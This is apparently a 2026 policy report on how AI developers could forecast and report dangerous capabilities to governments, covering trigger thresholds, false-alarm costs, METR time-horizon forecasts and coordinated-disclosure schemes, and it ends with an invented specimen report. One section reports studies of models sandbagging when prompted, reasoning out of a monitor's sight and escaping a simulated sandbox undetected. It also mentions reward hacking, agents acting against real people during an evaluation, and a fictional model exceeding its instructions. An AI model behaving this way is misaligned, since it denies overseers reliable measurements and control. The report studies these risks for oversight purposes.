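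AISI's hacking tests show a similar gap between having separate skills and combining them. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level puzzles, which test skills separately, but finished a 32-step attack in only three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. When a test's steps must be done in order, failure at an early step can hide a later ability. On another simulated network, which included industrial equipment, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT section, so the test could not measure how well it would have handled the equipment.

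There is also evidence that abilities tend to rise together. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 within a category and still 0.68 across categories. In Zhu's data, one component accounted for 79.4% of the variation across twelve benchmarks. If all abilities improve at once, a precursor is mostly another measure of general capability, and a developer could use a general score as the trigger.

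Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for this pattern. The "deep" explanation is that a single underlying ability improves performance on everything, and the "contingent" one is that developers work separately on many abilities at the same time. Precursors are more useful if the contingent explanation is right, because progress on one ability then reveals less about the others.

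The evidence is mixed. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, so the model's hacking skill fits the deep explanation. But Zhu could usually predict a model's score on an unseen benchmark slightly better from several factors than from one, although one factor did better with some statistical methods. Zhu's benchmarks cover subjects such as academic knowledge and professional work, so they are only indirect evidence about dangerous abilities.

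### A capability threshold reached

The latest point at which to trigger a report is when a test shows that the model has reached a capability level fixed in advance. The evidence is strong by then, and false alarms should be few. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes a precedent in public health. World Health Organization rules require countries to report certain diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, even if there is only one case. A government could likewise list capabilities and require a report the first time any of them appears.

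A list of thresholds misses dangers that are not on it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI's 2023 safety framework did not cover scheming, which later became a concern in tests of its models. Thresholds can also miss behaviour that emerges only in use. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic carried out before using the model more widely inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that review, during monitored internal use.

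The simplest way for a developer to avoid triggering a report is to define the trigger vaguely. Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use them, but honest experts could disagree about what "significantly" means. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the company 25% for how well it had quantified its thresholds. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers resist precise triggers because ambiguity gives them more bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

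*4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (TIME, 2024) proposes that a company make a disclosure when it first observes that a model has a "novel and major capability", as defined in the company's own safety plan. The company would disclose very little: that the model has such a capability, but not how the company achieved it. The disclosure would be public, possibly through the government's AI Safety Institute, which could keep the company's name secret. The measure could be a law or a voluntary commitment. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the proposal after disagreeing about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed. They were looking for measures they could both support.

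Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal differs from Pistillo and Stix's zoning taxonomy in purpose as well as timing. Ball and Kokotajlo want citizens to know what companies are building so that they can debate AI policy. Pistillo and Stix want specialists to have time to prepare, so they would send more information, earlier, to a restricted audience.

The shorter notice, a yes-or-no statement, reveals few trade secrets, takes little time to write and does not require a theory of how capabilities develop. In the case of Mythos Preview, the public could have learned about the model's hacking ability up to six weeks earlier. But the notice would give no warning before the capability existed, and a company with a vague safety plan would rarely have to disclose anything. Anonymity would also be weak, since only a handful of companies could have produced such a result. Because the notice is public, attackers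 and defenders would learn of the capability at the same time, and defenders would not have enough information to prepare for it.

### The gap between reporting and pausing

Reaching a threshold may also require a developer to pause training or release. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that the threshold for reporting should be lower than the threshold for pausing, with a "significant buffer" between them. In her scheme, technical staff report to a project's leaders, but the reasoning also applies to companies that report to a government.

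Filing a report does a company little harm, while a pause can make it lose its lead over competitors. If the same test result triggers both, staff have a strong incentive not to find it. A separate, lower reporting level weakens that incentive and gives officials time to consider what they would do if the model improved further. A government can also define a reporting level precisely even if the danger level above it is uncertain. This precision matters because uncertainty about a threshold can undermine cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments in which players contribute money to prevent a simulated climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapses when they do not know where the catastrophic threshold is, even among players who want to cooperate.

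The gap between the reporting level *R* and the pausing level *P* must allow for how much a model can improve between tests. If the largest improvement from one test to the next is *s*, a model just below *R* at one test may be almost at *R + s* at the next. The gap must therefore be at least *s*, or the first report may come when the model should already have been paused. To leave time for *n* more tests after the report, the gap must be at least *(n + 1)s*.

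Recent values of *s* may be very large. Cheng and colleagues measured how much simulated money Anthropic's models could steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. For models since Claude Opus 4.5, the amount doubled about every 0.7 months. At that rate, it would grow roughly twentyfold between quarterly reports. The estimate is rough because the test used only 12 contracts, but it suggests that quarterly reports alone would be too slow.

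More frequent testing reduces *s*. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in 2025 OpenAI's safety framework called for new evaluations whenever effective compute doubled, while Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for a sixfold one. Over a hundredfold increase, those rules would produce six, three and two rounds of tests. She recommends reporting at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a listed capability appears, so that one trigger can catch what another misses.

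### What false alarms cost

Lowering the reporting threshold also produces more reports about models that never become dangerous. As an invented example, suppose developers run 100 model tests a year and four involve a dangerous capability. A late trigger catches 60% of the dangerous cases and gives a false alarm in 2% of the other 96. An early trigger catches 95% of the dangerous cases but gives a false alarm in 20% of the others.

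| Invented example, per year | Late trigger | Early trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities reported | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Dangerous capabilities missed | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| False reports | 1.9 | 19.2 |
| All reports | 4.3 | 23.0 |
| Share of reports that are true | 56% | 17% |

The early trigger misses far fewer dangerous capabilities, but it gives the recipient more than five times as many reports to read. It raises about 12 more false alarms for each additional dangerous capability it catches. If every report takes two weeks of an expert's time, the annual workload rises from about nine weeks to 46, roughly one full-time job. The extra work is worthwhile if the missed capability could have led to a disaster, provided the coordinator can find the experts.

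Trust may be a greater problem than workload. More than half of the reports from the late trigger are true, compared with only about one in six from the early trigger. Mengesha warns that false positives damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards. If tired officials began to ignore reports at random, the early trigger would lose its advantage once they followed up fewer than 63% of them. At 63%, the number it catches would fall from 3.8 to 2.4, which is what the late trigger catches when officials follow up every report.

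These results depend heavily on how common dangerous capabilities are. If one test in 100 involved a dangerous capability, fewer than 5% of the early trigger's reports would be true, compared with about 54% if 20 in 100 did. A trigger that produces too many false alarms today could therefore become reasonable as models improve, even if its accuracy stays the same.

How a report is worded also affects trust. If a developer reports that a model has a specified precursor, rather than that it is dangerous, the report remains correct even if the dangerous ability never follows. Officials can then treat it as a reason for further testing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a second test confirms 90% of the real cases and rejects 80% of the false alarms. Of the early trigger's 23 reports, about seven would remain, and 3.4 of them would be true. Officials would still catch more real cases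 than with the late trigger and would have only about seven reports to examine in depth, but someone would have to run 23 follow-up tests quickly enough to preserve the lead time.

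## Can developers tell that a capability is coming?

Developers can predict a model's overall performance from compute fairly well, but they can predict when it will gain a specific ability, such as writing exploits, only in some cases. Even once a model has an ability, developers may not know its full extent, because tests of the strongest models now often establish only a minimum.

### Overall performance and scaling laws

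Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a text. Loss measures how wrong those predictions are on average, so a lower loss is better. Scaling laws predict this loss from figures such as the amount of compute. One common form is

L(C) = E + A × C<sup>−α</sup>

Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the compute. *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The developer estimates *A* and *α* by training a series of small models. If *α* were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would remove about 11% of the loss above *E*. With these estimates, the developer can extend the curve to a much larger model before paying to train it. For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, treats total loss as predictable before training.

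An official can't learn much from loss alone, because it is an average over every kind of text. A model could become far better at a rare skill, such as exploiting memory errors, with almost no effect on the average.

### Why smooth loss need not mean smooth ability

Suppose a hacking task has 20 steps, the model has to get all of them right, and success at one step does not affect the next.

| Success rate at each step | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
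|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the whole task | 1% | 12% | 36% | 82% |

The model improves gradually at each step, yet it goes from almost always failing the task to usually completing it. A developer that counted only complete successes would see scores near zero for all its small models and have nothing to extrapolate from. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives this flat performance at small scales as a reason why some abilities are hard to predict.

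Capabilities are easier to predict when tests give credit for partial progress. This is one advantage of ExploitBench, which divides exploit writing into 16 capabilities. But according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), well-chosen metrics remove only some of the irregularity in how performance changes with model size. On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones. On others, performance falls and then rises as models get larger, so a developer that tested only small models would predict a decline.

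Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data to find out how often the simplest method works, which is to assume that task performance, after a mathematical transformation, follows a straight line as loss falls. They found a close fit in 39% of cases. Changes to the experiment that seemed harmless could alter the trend completely. A more flexible curve might fit some of the other 61%, but the developer would have to choose the right curve before seeing the result.

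The training data also matters. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites research in which models pretrained on the same data had the same capabilities at the same loss, even when their size and design differed. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that models trained with the same compute can perform differently on tasks if their data differs. A developer therefore has an advantage over outsiders, because it knows what data it is using. It loses much of that advantage if it changes the mixture, for example by adding a lot more code. Later stages of training, which teach a model to use tools and solve problems, add uncertainty that pretraining loss does not capture.

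### Studies of specific abilities

The most direct test of a forecasting method is to apply it to the past. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six methods this way in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They sorted 38 models by release date, fitted each method to the older models and predicted the newer models' scores on six benchmarks. Two methods predicted scores directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, then converted it into a benchmark score. That measure was either Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, or the main factor underlying a model's scores on many benchmarks.

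| Typical error, in percentage points | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| By way of Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| By way of the common factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods used the release date. This fits Zhu's finding that compute adds little once the date is known, and it suggests that officials could make a rough forecast without secret information. With an error of eight points, forecasters can tell that a model will probably do well on a test, but not which month it will pass a threshold. The size of the error is uncertain because only a few models were at the frontier in each period. The methods also ignore gains from letting a model compute for longer when it answers, so Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low.

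More precise forecasts are possible for very simple abilities. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicts when an induction head, a small mechanism that continues a pattern from earlier in the text, will appear in an individual training run. The method uses a precursor signal inside the model to estimate a range for when the mechanism will emerge. To measure false alarms, the researchers created runs in which the mechanism could not emerge, by removing necessary data or changing the model's design. The method then passed a blind test with rules the researchers had fixed in advance.

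This is good evidence that an abrupt ability can have a detectable warning sign. But an induction head is much simpler than hacking, and nobody has identified an equivalent internal signal for writing exploits. The method also needs access to the model during training, so a government would depend on the developer to use it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes research in which training on a particular task caused the ability to emerge in less capable models than it otherwise would. A developer could therefore train small models specifically on a dangerous task, find out how large they have to be to succeed, and estimate when models without that special training will be able to do it. The review also covers forecasts of tendencies such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. One method predicts reward hacking from measurements taken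 during training. Given one run that later led to reward hacking and one that did not, it would rank them correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is useful for deciding which runs to examine, but it would produce many false alarms if the behaviour were rare.

Biological weapons present a different problem, because the important quantity is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Measuring uplift requires studies with human participants, which can take months. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes estimating it for new models from public benchmarks:

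U ≈ β<sub>1</sub>B<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>B<sub>2</sub> + … + β<sub>n</sub>B<sub>n</sub>

*U* is the uplift, each *B* is a benchmark score, and each *β* measures how strongly that score is associated with uplift in studies of older models. For biology, the benchmarks might include graduate-level exams and a test of how reliably a model follows instructions. The method would be fast, but it requires human studies of enough older models to estimate the *β* values. It also assumes that the relationship holds for models more capable than any in those studies.

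### A worked example: METR's time horizons

The best-known trend in AI capabilities comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that the model completes half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon may take much less than ten hours to finish such a task.

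Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. To estimate when they will reach 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work, one first calculates how many doublings that requires:

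log<sub>2</sub>(160 / 27) ≈ 2.57

Multiplying by a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 9 months, or August 2027 counting from the date of the report. A doubling time of 3 months would give about 8 months (July 2027), and one of 5 months would give about 13 (December 2027).

The range of doubling times is reasonable but not certain. The estimate in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) depended heavily on the starting year. The doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. If growth returned to the slowest of those rates, a 160-hour horizon would be more than 16 months away.

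The current level is even less certain than the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the people METR timed were all faster or all slower than average, by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 27-hour starting point could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

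| Months until a 160-hour horizon | Starting at 12 hours | Starting at 27 hours | Starting at 62 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3 months | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Doubling every 5 months | 19 | 13 | 7 |

Results for the longest tasks call for further caution. In January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) notes that most of the human times in the November set are estimates too. Equal multiples of task length are also not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases,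 and part of the historical growth came from that easier range.

### What a regulator could do with the range

A range of 8 to 13 months is enough for planning. A regulator could prepare for the earlier date by hiring technical staff and paying for harder tests, which take a long time to build. It could also ask each developer whether its unreleased models are ahead of the public trend. The EU's code of practice already asks developers for forecasts, which officials could compare with the public trend.

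Using new measurements to narrow the range would be harder. After 3.6 months, doubling times of 3, 3.6 and 5 months would produce horizons of about 62, 54 and 44 hours. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 in January ran from just under 3 hours to about 12. With that much uncertainty, a regulator could not tell from one new result which forecast was right and would have to wait for several models.

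The range would not justify restricting a particular model, because a time horizon measures the length of mostly harmless software tasks. It does not directly measure dangerous capabilities involving weapons, hacking or escape from human control. A model might need only seconds to give some kinds of dangerous help. The range would not help defenders much either, because it does not show them what to patch. AISI's separate trend for hacking tasks is closer to what they need.

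Progress on software may also be a poor guide to other abilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models on the results. METR's November tests included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

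Naam (2026), an author and investor, goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that the trend greatly overstates what models can do in real work. He used data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a 160-hour horizon as a month of an employee's work. It is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success, whereas an employer needs work to succeed most of the time.

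### Measuring an ability that already exists

Forecasts depend on accurate measurements of current models, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" in which benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says the science of evaluating capabilities is not fully mature. It notes that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all warned that they could not rule out some harmful abilities in their models.

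Forecasts can be too low because of weak elicitation, meaning tests that don't bring out a model's full ability. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools, and it solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. The best public set-up using the same model solved 62.2%. For January 2026, they predicted a score of 54% with the simple tools and 87% with the best ones, a gap more than three times as large as their method's typical error. A developer that tests its models with simple tools could therefore report a dangerous ability too late, even if its forecasting method is excellent.

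Some abilities become clear only after release. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) mentions AI agents that wrote a web browser and a compiler (a program that turns source code into instructions for a computer), and others that converted a large game to run on a new platform. These projects would have taken people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than expected from the agents' measured time horizons, partly because the tasks had unusually precise specifications.

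Another problem is that a test measures a model's ability less precisely when the model solves most of it. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By June the problem had grown. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's ability. METR judged the model roughly on trend, relying partly on a small amount of additional information from Anthropic.

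This dependence on the developer increased with the next model. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information supplied by Anthropic and knowledge of earlier models. Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had ten working days to run a few of its own tests. Such information can reveal more than a benchmark, but an outside body that relies on it cannot fully check the developer's account. This matters most when the argument for safety is that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, as it largely was when METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October.

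Outside evaluators can still learn of a new level of ability before the public does. On September 23, METR concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was "a substantial step" above Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) published this on November 9, 47 days later. A capability report could have reached a government in that time.

Evaluators can also temporarily lose the capacity to test. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after agents in one of its tests acted against real people. By October 1 it could resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A government that relies on a single evaluator may therefore have no independent measurement when a new model needs testing.

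### When a model knows that it is in a test

Evaluators usually assume that a model is trying to succeed. This is wrong if the model recognises a test and performs worse on purpose, or behaves well only while someone is watching. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a December 2025 AISI report, says that models could sometimes underperform strategically when researchers prompted them to. AISI had not found models attempting it spontaneously. The prompted results do not show how likely models are to underperform on their own.

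Evaluators can look for this behaviour by reading the reasoning that many models write down while they work. That method is becoming less dependable. AISI uses the term monitorability for how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives details of the main findings:

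- **Reasoning without writing it down.** GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best earlier model in the comparison could do this only with problems of about 6 minutes.
- **Control over written reasoning.** Recent models were better at leaving out specified content when researchers told them to, but found it hard to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
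- **Avoiding a monitor.** Researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The figure for earlier models was below 15%.
- **Different behaviour under monitoring.** Models sometimes performed differently depending on whether they were being monitored.

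The 45% figure comes from a pre-release version of the model without its safeguards, and it leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Counting those runs, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, and its tests do not show how often models would hide their reasoning without being told to.

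Developers could report a model's ability to avoid a monitor. That ability also makes other capability reports less reliable, because a model that can solve harder problems without visible reasoning gives testers fewer chances to notice that it has recognised a test or is holding back. A low score is then weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability.

### How past forecasts turned out

Developers seldom publish dated forecasts that outsiders can check. The clearest exception is OpenAI's work on GPT-4, described in 2023. OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss from models that used no more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also predicted the success rate on a set of programming problems, using models with up to a thousandth of the compute. That forecast was right for most of the problems, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. On a reasoning task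 called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Evaluators and independent researchers have made most of the other forecasts that can be checked. Their errors show how hard forecasting is, even with good public data. But developers may know more about unreleased models, so these errors don't establish how accurate a developer's private forecasts would be.

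Some changes came faster than forecast. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both of AISI's trends for hacking, as the first section described. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to set out how oversight might deteriorate. It was right about the direction of change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties it tracked had weakened, "some faster than we anticipated".

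Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) looked back at arguments for very rapid progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, and METR later estimated its time horizon at about three and a half hours. Progress had been faster than the historical rate, but without the large jump those arguments had suggested.

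A predicted slowdown has not happened either. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. In November, METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold growth a year. The prediction could still come true in 2027.

Cotra's January 2026 forecast currently looks much more accurate than her later revision. In January she estimated that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. When Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she decided that her forecast was much too low and raised it to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure was 27 hours, though the comparison is imperfect because the tasks had changed. She had revised her forecast largely because of one new model, whose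 horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

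## What would a report contain, and who would act on it?

A capability report does little good unless people can check it and act on it. The most detailed proposal borrows its structure from software security, where people who find flaws have long faced a similar problem of how to warn defenders without the warning also reaching attackers.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in software that hospitals use. If she publishes it immediately, attackers can exploit it before a fix exists. If she keeps quiet, the hospitals remain exposed, and somebody less scrupulous may find the same flaw. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a way of telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else. It usually runs as follows:

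1. The finder reports the flaw to the vendor, the organisation that makes the software.
2. The vendor confirms that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
3. The vendor develops and tests a fix.
4. The finder and the vendor publish the flaw together with the fix.
5. The organisations that run the software install the fix.

According to CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, the people handling a security flaw keep asking what to do with what they know and who else needs to know it, until the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". CERT/CC, based at Carnegie Mellon University, is a third party that helps coordinate disclosure when a flaw affects several vendors or when a finder and a vendor disagree. It generally aims to publish a flaw 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, but it will negotiate the date and may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw.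 CISA also coordinates disclosures for the US government through its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, and tries to get everyone involved to publish at the same time. A flaw becomes harder to keep secret as more parties join and more time passes.

The process is harder to apply to AI capabilities. A vendor can repair its own product, but an AI developer can only restrict its own model, because the weaknesses the model could exploit are in other people's software, laboratories and supply chains. CERT/CC's deadline also puts pressure on vendors, because their flaws will be made public even if they do nothing. Publishing a dangerous capability would put much less pressure on anyone to fix the weaknesses and might help attackers.

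### From finder to coordinator to defender

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues adapted the process to AI in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. They interviewed 66 experts from governments, AI companies, think tanks, testing organisations and universities, and revised the design in response to their criticism. One of the strongest points of agreement was that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague.

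In the scheme proposed by O'Brien and colleagues, the finder is whoever first identifies a capability. This will usually be the developer, but it could be a government tester, an independent researcher or a contractor such as METR. The finder sends a report to the coordinator, which ranks it and passes it to the defenders. For the ranking, they suggest a scale like the one CISA uses for software flaws, which leads directly to a decision such as "Track" or "Act". The categories would need rough numerical definitions. Otherwise, one official might call a capability "high" if it could be expected to cause 10 deaths, while another might require 1,000.

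The defenders would belong to working groups, one for each kind of danger, with a lead agency chosen in advance.

| Danger | Proposed lead |
|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Department of Homeland Security |
| Biological weapons | Department of Health and Human Services |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration |
| Hacking | CISA |
| Deception, persuasion and political manipulation | CISA |
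| Models acting autonomously | A team inside the coordinator |

The coordinator could then send a report to a whole group of agencies at once, and each would already know which others to work with. If a capability threatened hundreds of lives, the matter would go to the president and the National Security Council.

### The cyber scenario

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an invented case:

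1. Partway through a training run, a developer's tests show that its model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure without human help.
2. The developer reports this to the coordinator.
3. The coordinator passes the report to CISA, which leads the working group on hacking.
4. CISA repeats the evaluation, finds the result alarming and informs the National Security Council. Meanwhile the developer tightens security around the model and restricts its use.
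5. Federal agencies and the developer use the model to find flaws in several infrastructure sectors so that the operators can fix them. Policymakers also require AI developers to protect their models better against theft.
6. A year later, a hostile state develops a similar model and attacks US infrastructure with it, to little effect.

Much of this happened in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, though without a central government coordinator. The invented version makes some generous assumptions. In it, Congress has paid for the testing capacity CISA needs to repeat the evaluation, as the paper recommends. Defenders also get a full year, about twice the lag AISI measured between closed and open-weight models on hacking. Finally, the ending depends on the first model finding most of the flaws the second will look for, which is uncertain because Mythos Preview often solved ExploitGym tasks with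 a different flaw from the one the testers had specified.

The scheme can succeed only if, until defenders are ready, adversaries either do not know that the capability exists or cannot get access to a model that has it. If the danger is that a model might escape control, its developer must also have security strong enough to contain it.

For a closed model, limited access is a more dependable protection than nobody noticing the capability, because a developer will often want to advertise what its model can do. Limited access fails if someone steals the weights, a dishonest employee misuses the model, or another developer catches up. Anyone can get access to an open-weight model, so the only protection is that nobody has noticed the capability. Each additional person who reads a report about such a model makes a leak more likely, so the coordinator should send it to very few people.

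A second scenario involves biology, where there is no software flaw to patch. Academic researchers discover that a biological design tool has become much better at designing viruses, and they expect similar tools to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. A government laboratory checks the finding. Agencies then ask the developer to limit who can use the tool, work with DNA suppliers on better ways to screen orders, and explore using the tool to develop vaccines. Restricting access could take days. Better screening and new vaccines would probably take longer than the warning period, so an early report would let agencies start this work sooner but might not give them enough time to finish it.

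### What to include and what to leave out

O'Brien and colleagues would have a report contain:

- the name and address of the developer, and of the evaluator if that is a separate organisation
- a standard identifier for the model
- a marking that shows how sensitive the information is
- all evaluations of dual-use capabilities during training and before release, with the results, the scale of the testing and who took part
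- current and planned mitigations, including plans for responding to an incident
- the computation used, the training time, the number and type of chips, and the location and provider of the computers

The reports would leave out the model's architecture (the design of its neural network), its training data, and the methods used to train and fine-tune it. This information is commercially valuable, and thieves could use it to build a competing system. Defenders can usually manage without it, because knowing what a model can do matters more to them than knowing how the developer built it.

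*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving the government more information and also sending part of each report to other readers.

| Information | Government | Participating developers | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, data, computation and training methods | Yes | No | No |
| Test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near-misses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
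| Safeguards, security standards and risk management | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In Kolt and colleagues' hacking example, only the government would learn where the data centres are and which known flaws exist in the software used for training. The government, developers and experts would all see evidence that a model can write malware or copy itself. To discourage free-riding, developers would receive information only if they contributed some. A developer could also report a dangerous capability to some government bodies and not others. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. For example, a new technique for controlling a model's behaviour is both a safeguard and a commercially useful advance.

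The two proposals disagree about whether officials need to know about training data. A forecast made before training should include a general description of the data, because there are no test results yet and the data is among the best clues to what the model will be able to do. Belfield gives the example of biological sequence data, which could suggest that a model will have dangerous biological abilities. A report on an observed capability can leave the description out, because officials can judge the capability from the test results.

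They also differ over whether rival developers should learn of a dangerous capability. A rival may have a model with the same capability but not have tested for it, so a warning could prompt it to check. But each additional recipient makes the report harder to keep secret, and learning that a capability is possible may encourage a rival to pursue it. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing the developer's name from reports to other companies, although readers might still guess it from the evaluations. A safer compromise would be for the coordinator to tell rivals which test to run but withhold the original result until defenders have had time to prepare.

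For reports before training, Belfield would also include the names of the internal and external testers and how many weeks they will have to test the model. Some of the information could be public and some confidential. For example, a company could state publicly that its security meets its commitments and give its home government the details of its protections. Training dates are harder to classify because evaluators need them to reserve staff, but a competitor could use them to time its own release.

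### A specimen report

The report below is fictional, including the company, the model and every figure.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Status** | **INVENTED EXAMPLE** |
| Sensitivity | Restricted to the coordinator and the lead agency for hacking |
| Developer and model | Northmere AI; Heron-3, unreleased, on day 61 of a planned 100-day training run |
| Type of report | Observed capability, with a forecast |
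| Capability | Finds and exploits previously unknown flaws in common server software without human help |
| Evidence | Succeeded against 11 of 40 internal test systems (28%; 95% confidence interval 16–43%). The previous model succeeded against 1 of 40. |
| Limits of the evidence | Two weeks of testing with standard tools, so the result is probably a minimum. No tests on industrial equipment. |
| Tendencies | Went beyond its instructions in 3 of 200 monitored runs, always inside the test network |
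| Forecast | Likely to succeed against more than half of the test systems by the end of training; low confidence |
| Who has access | 35 employees; no outside users; no release for at least 90 days |
| Mitigations | Test network disconnected from the internet; extra approval needed to use the model; incident plan attached |
| Computation | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations so far; chips and location in an annex for the coordinator only |
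| Could others do this? | Developer's estimate: another closed model within 3 months, an open-weight model within 4 to 8 |
| Specific flaws | Reported separately to the software's makers and not listed here |
| Request | Independent test within 10 working days; advice on which software makers should get early access |

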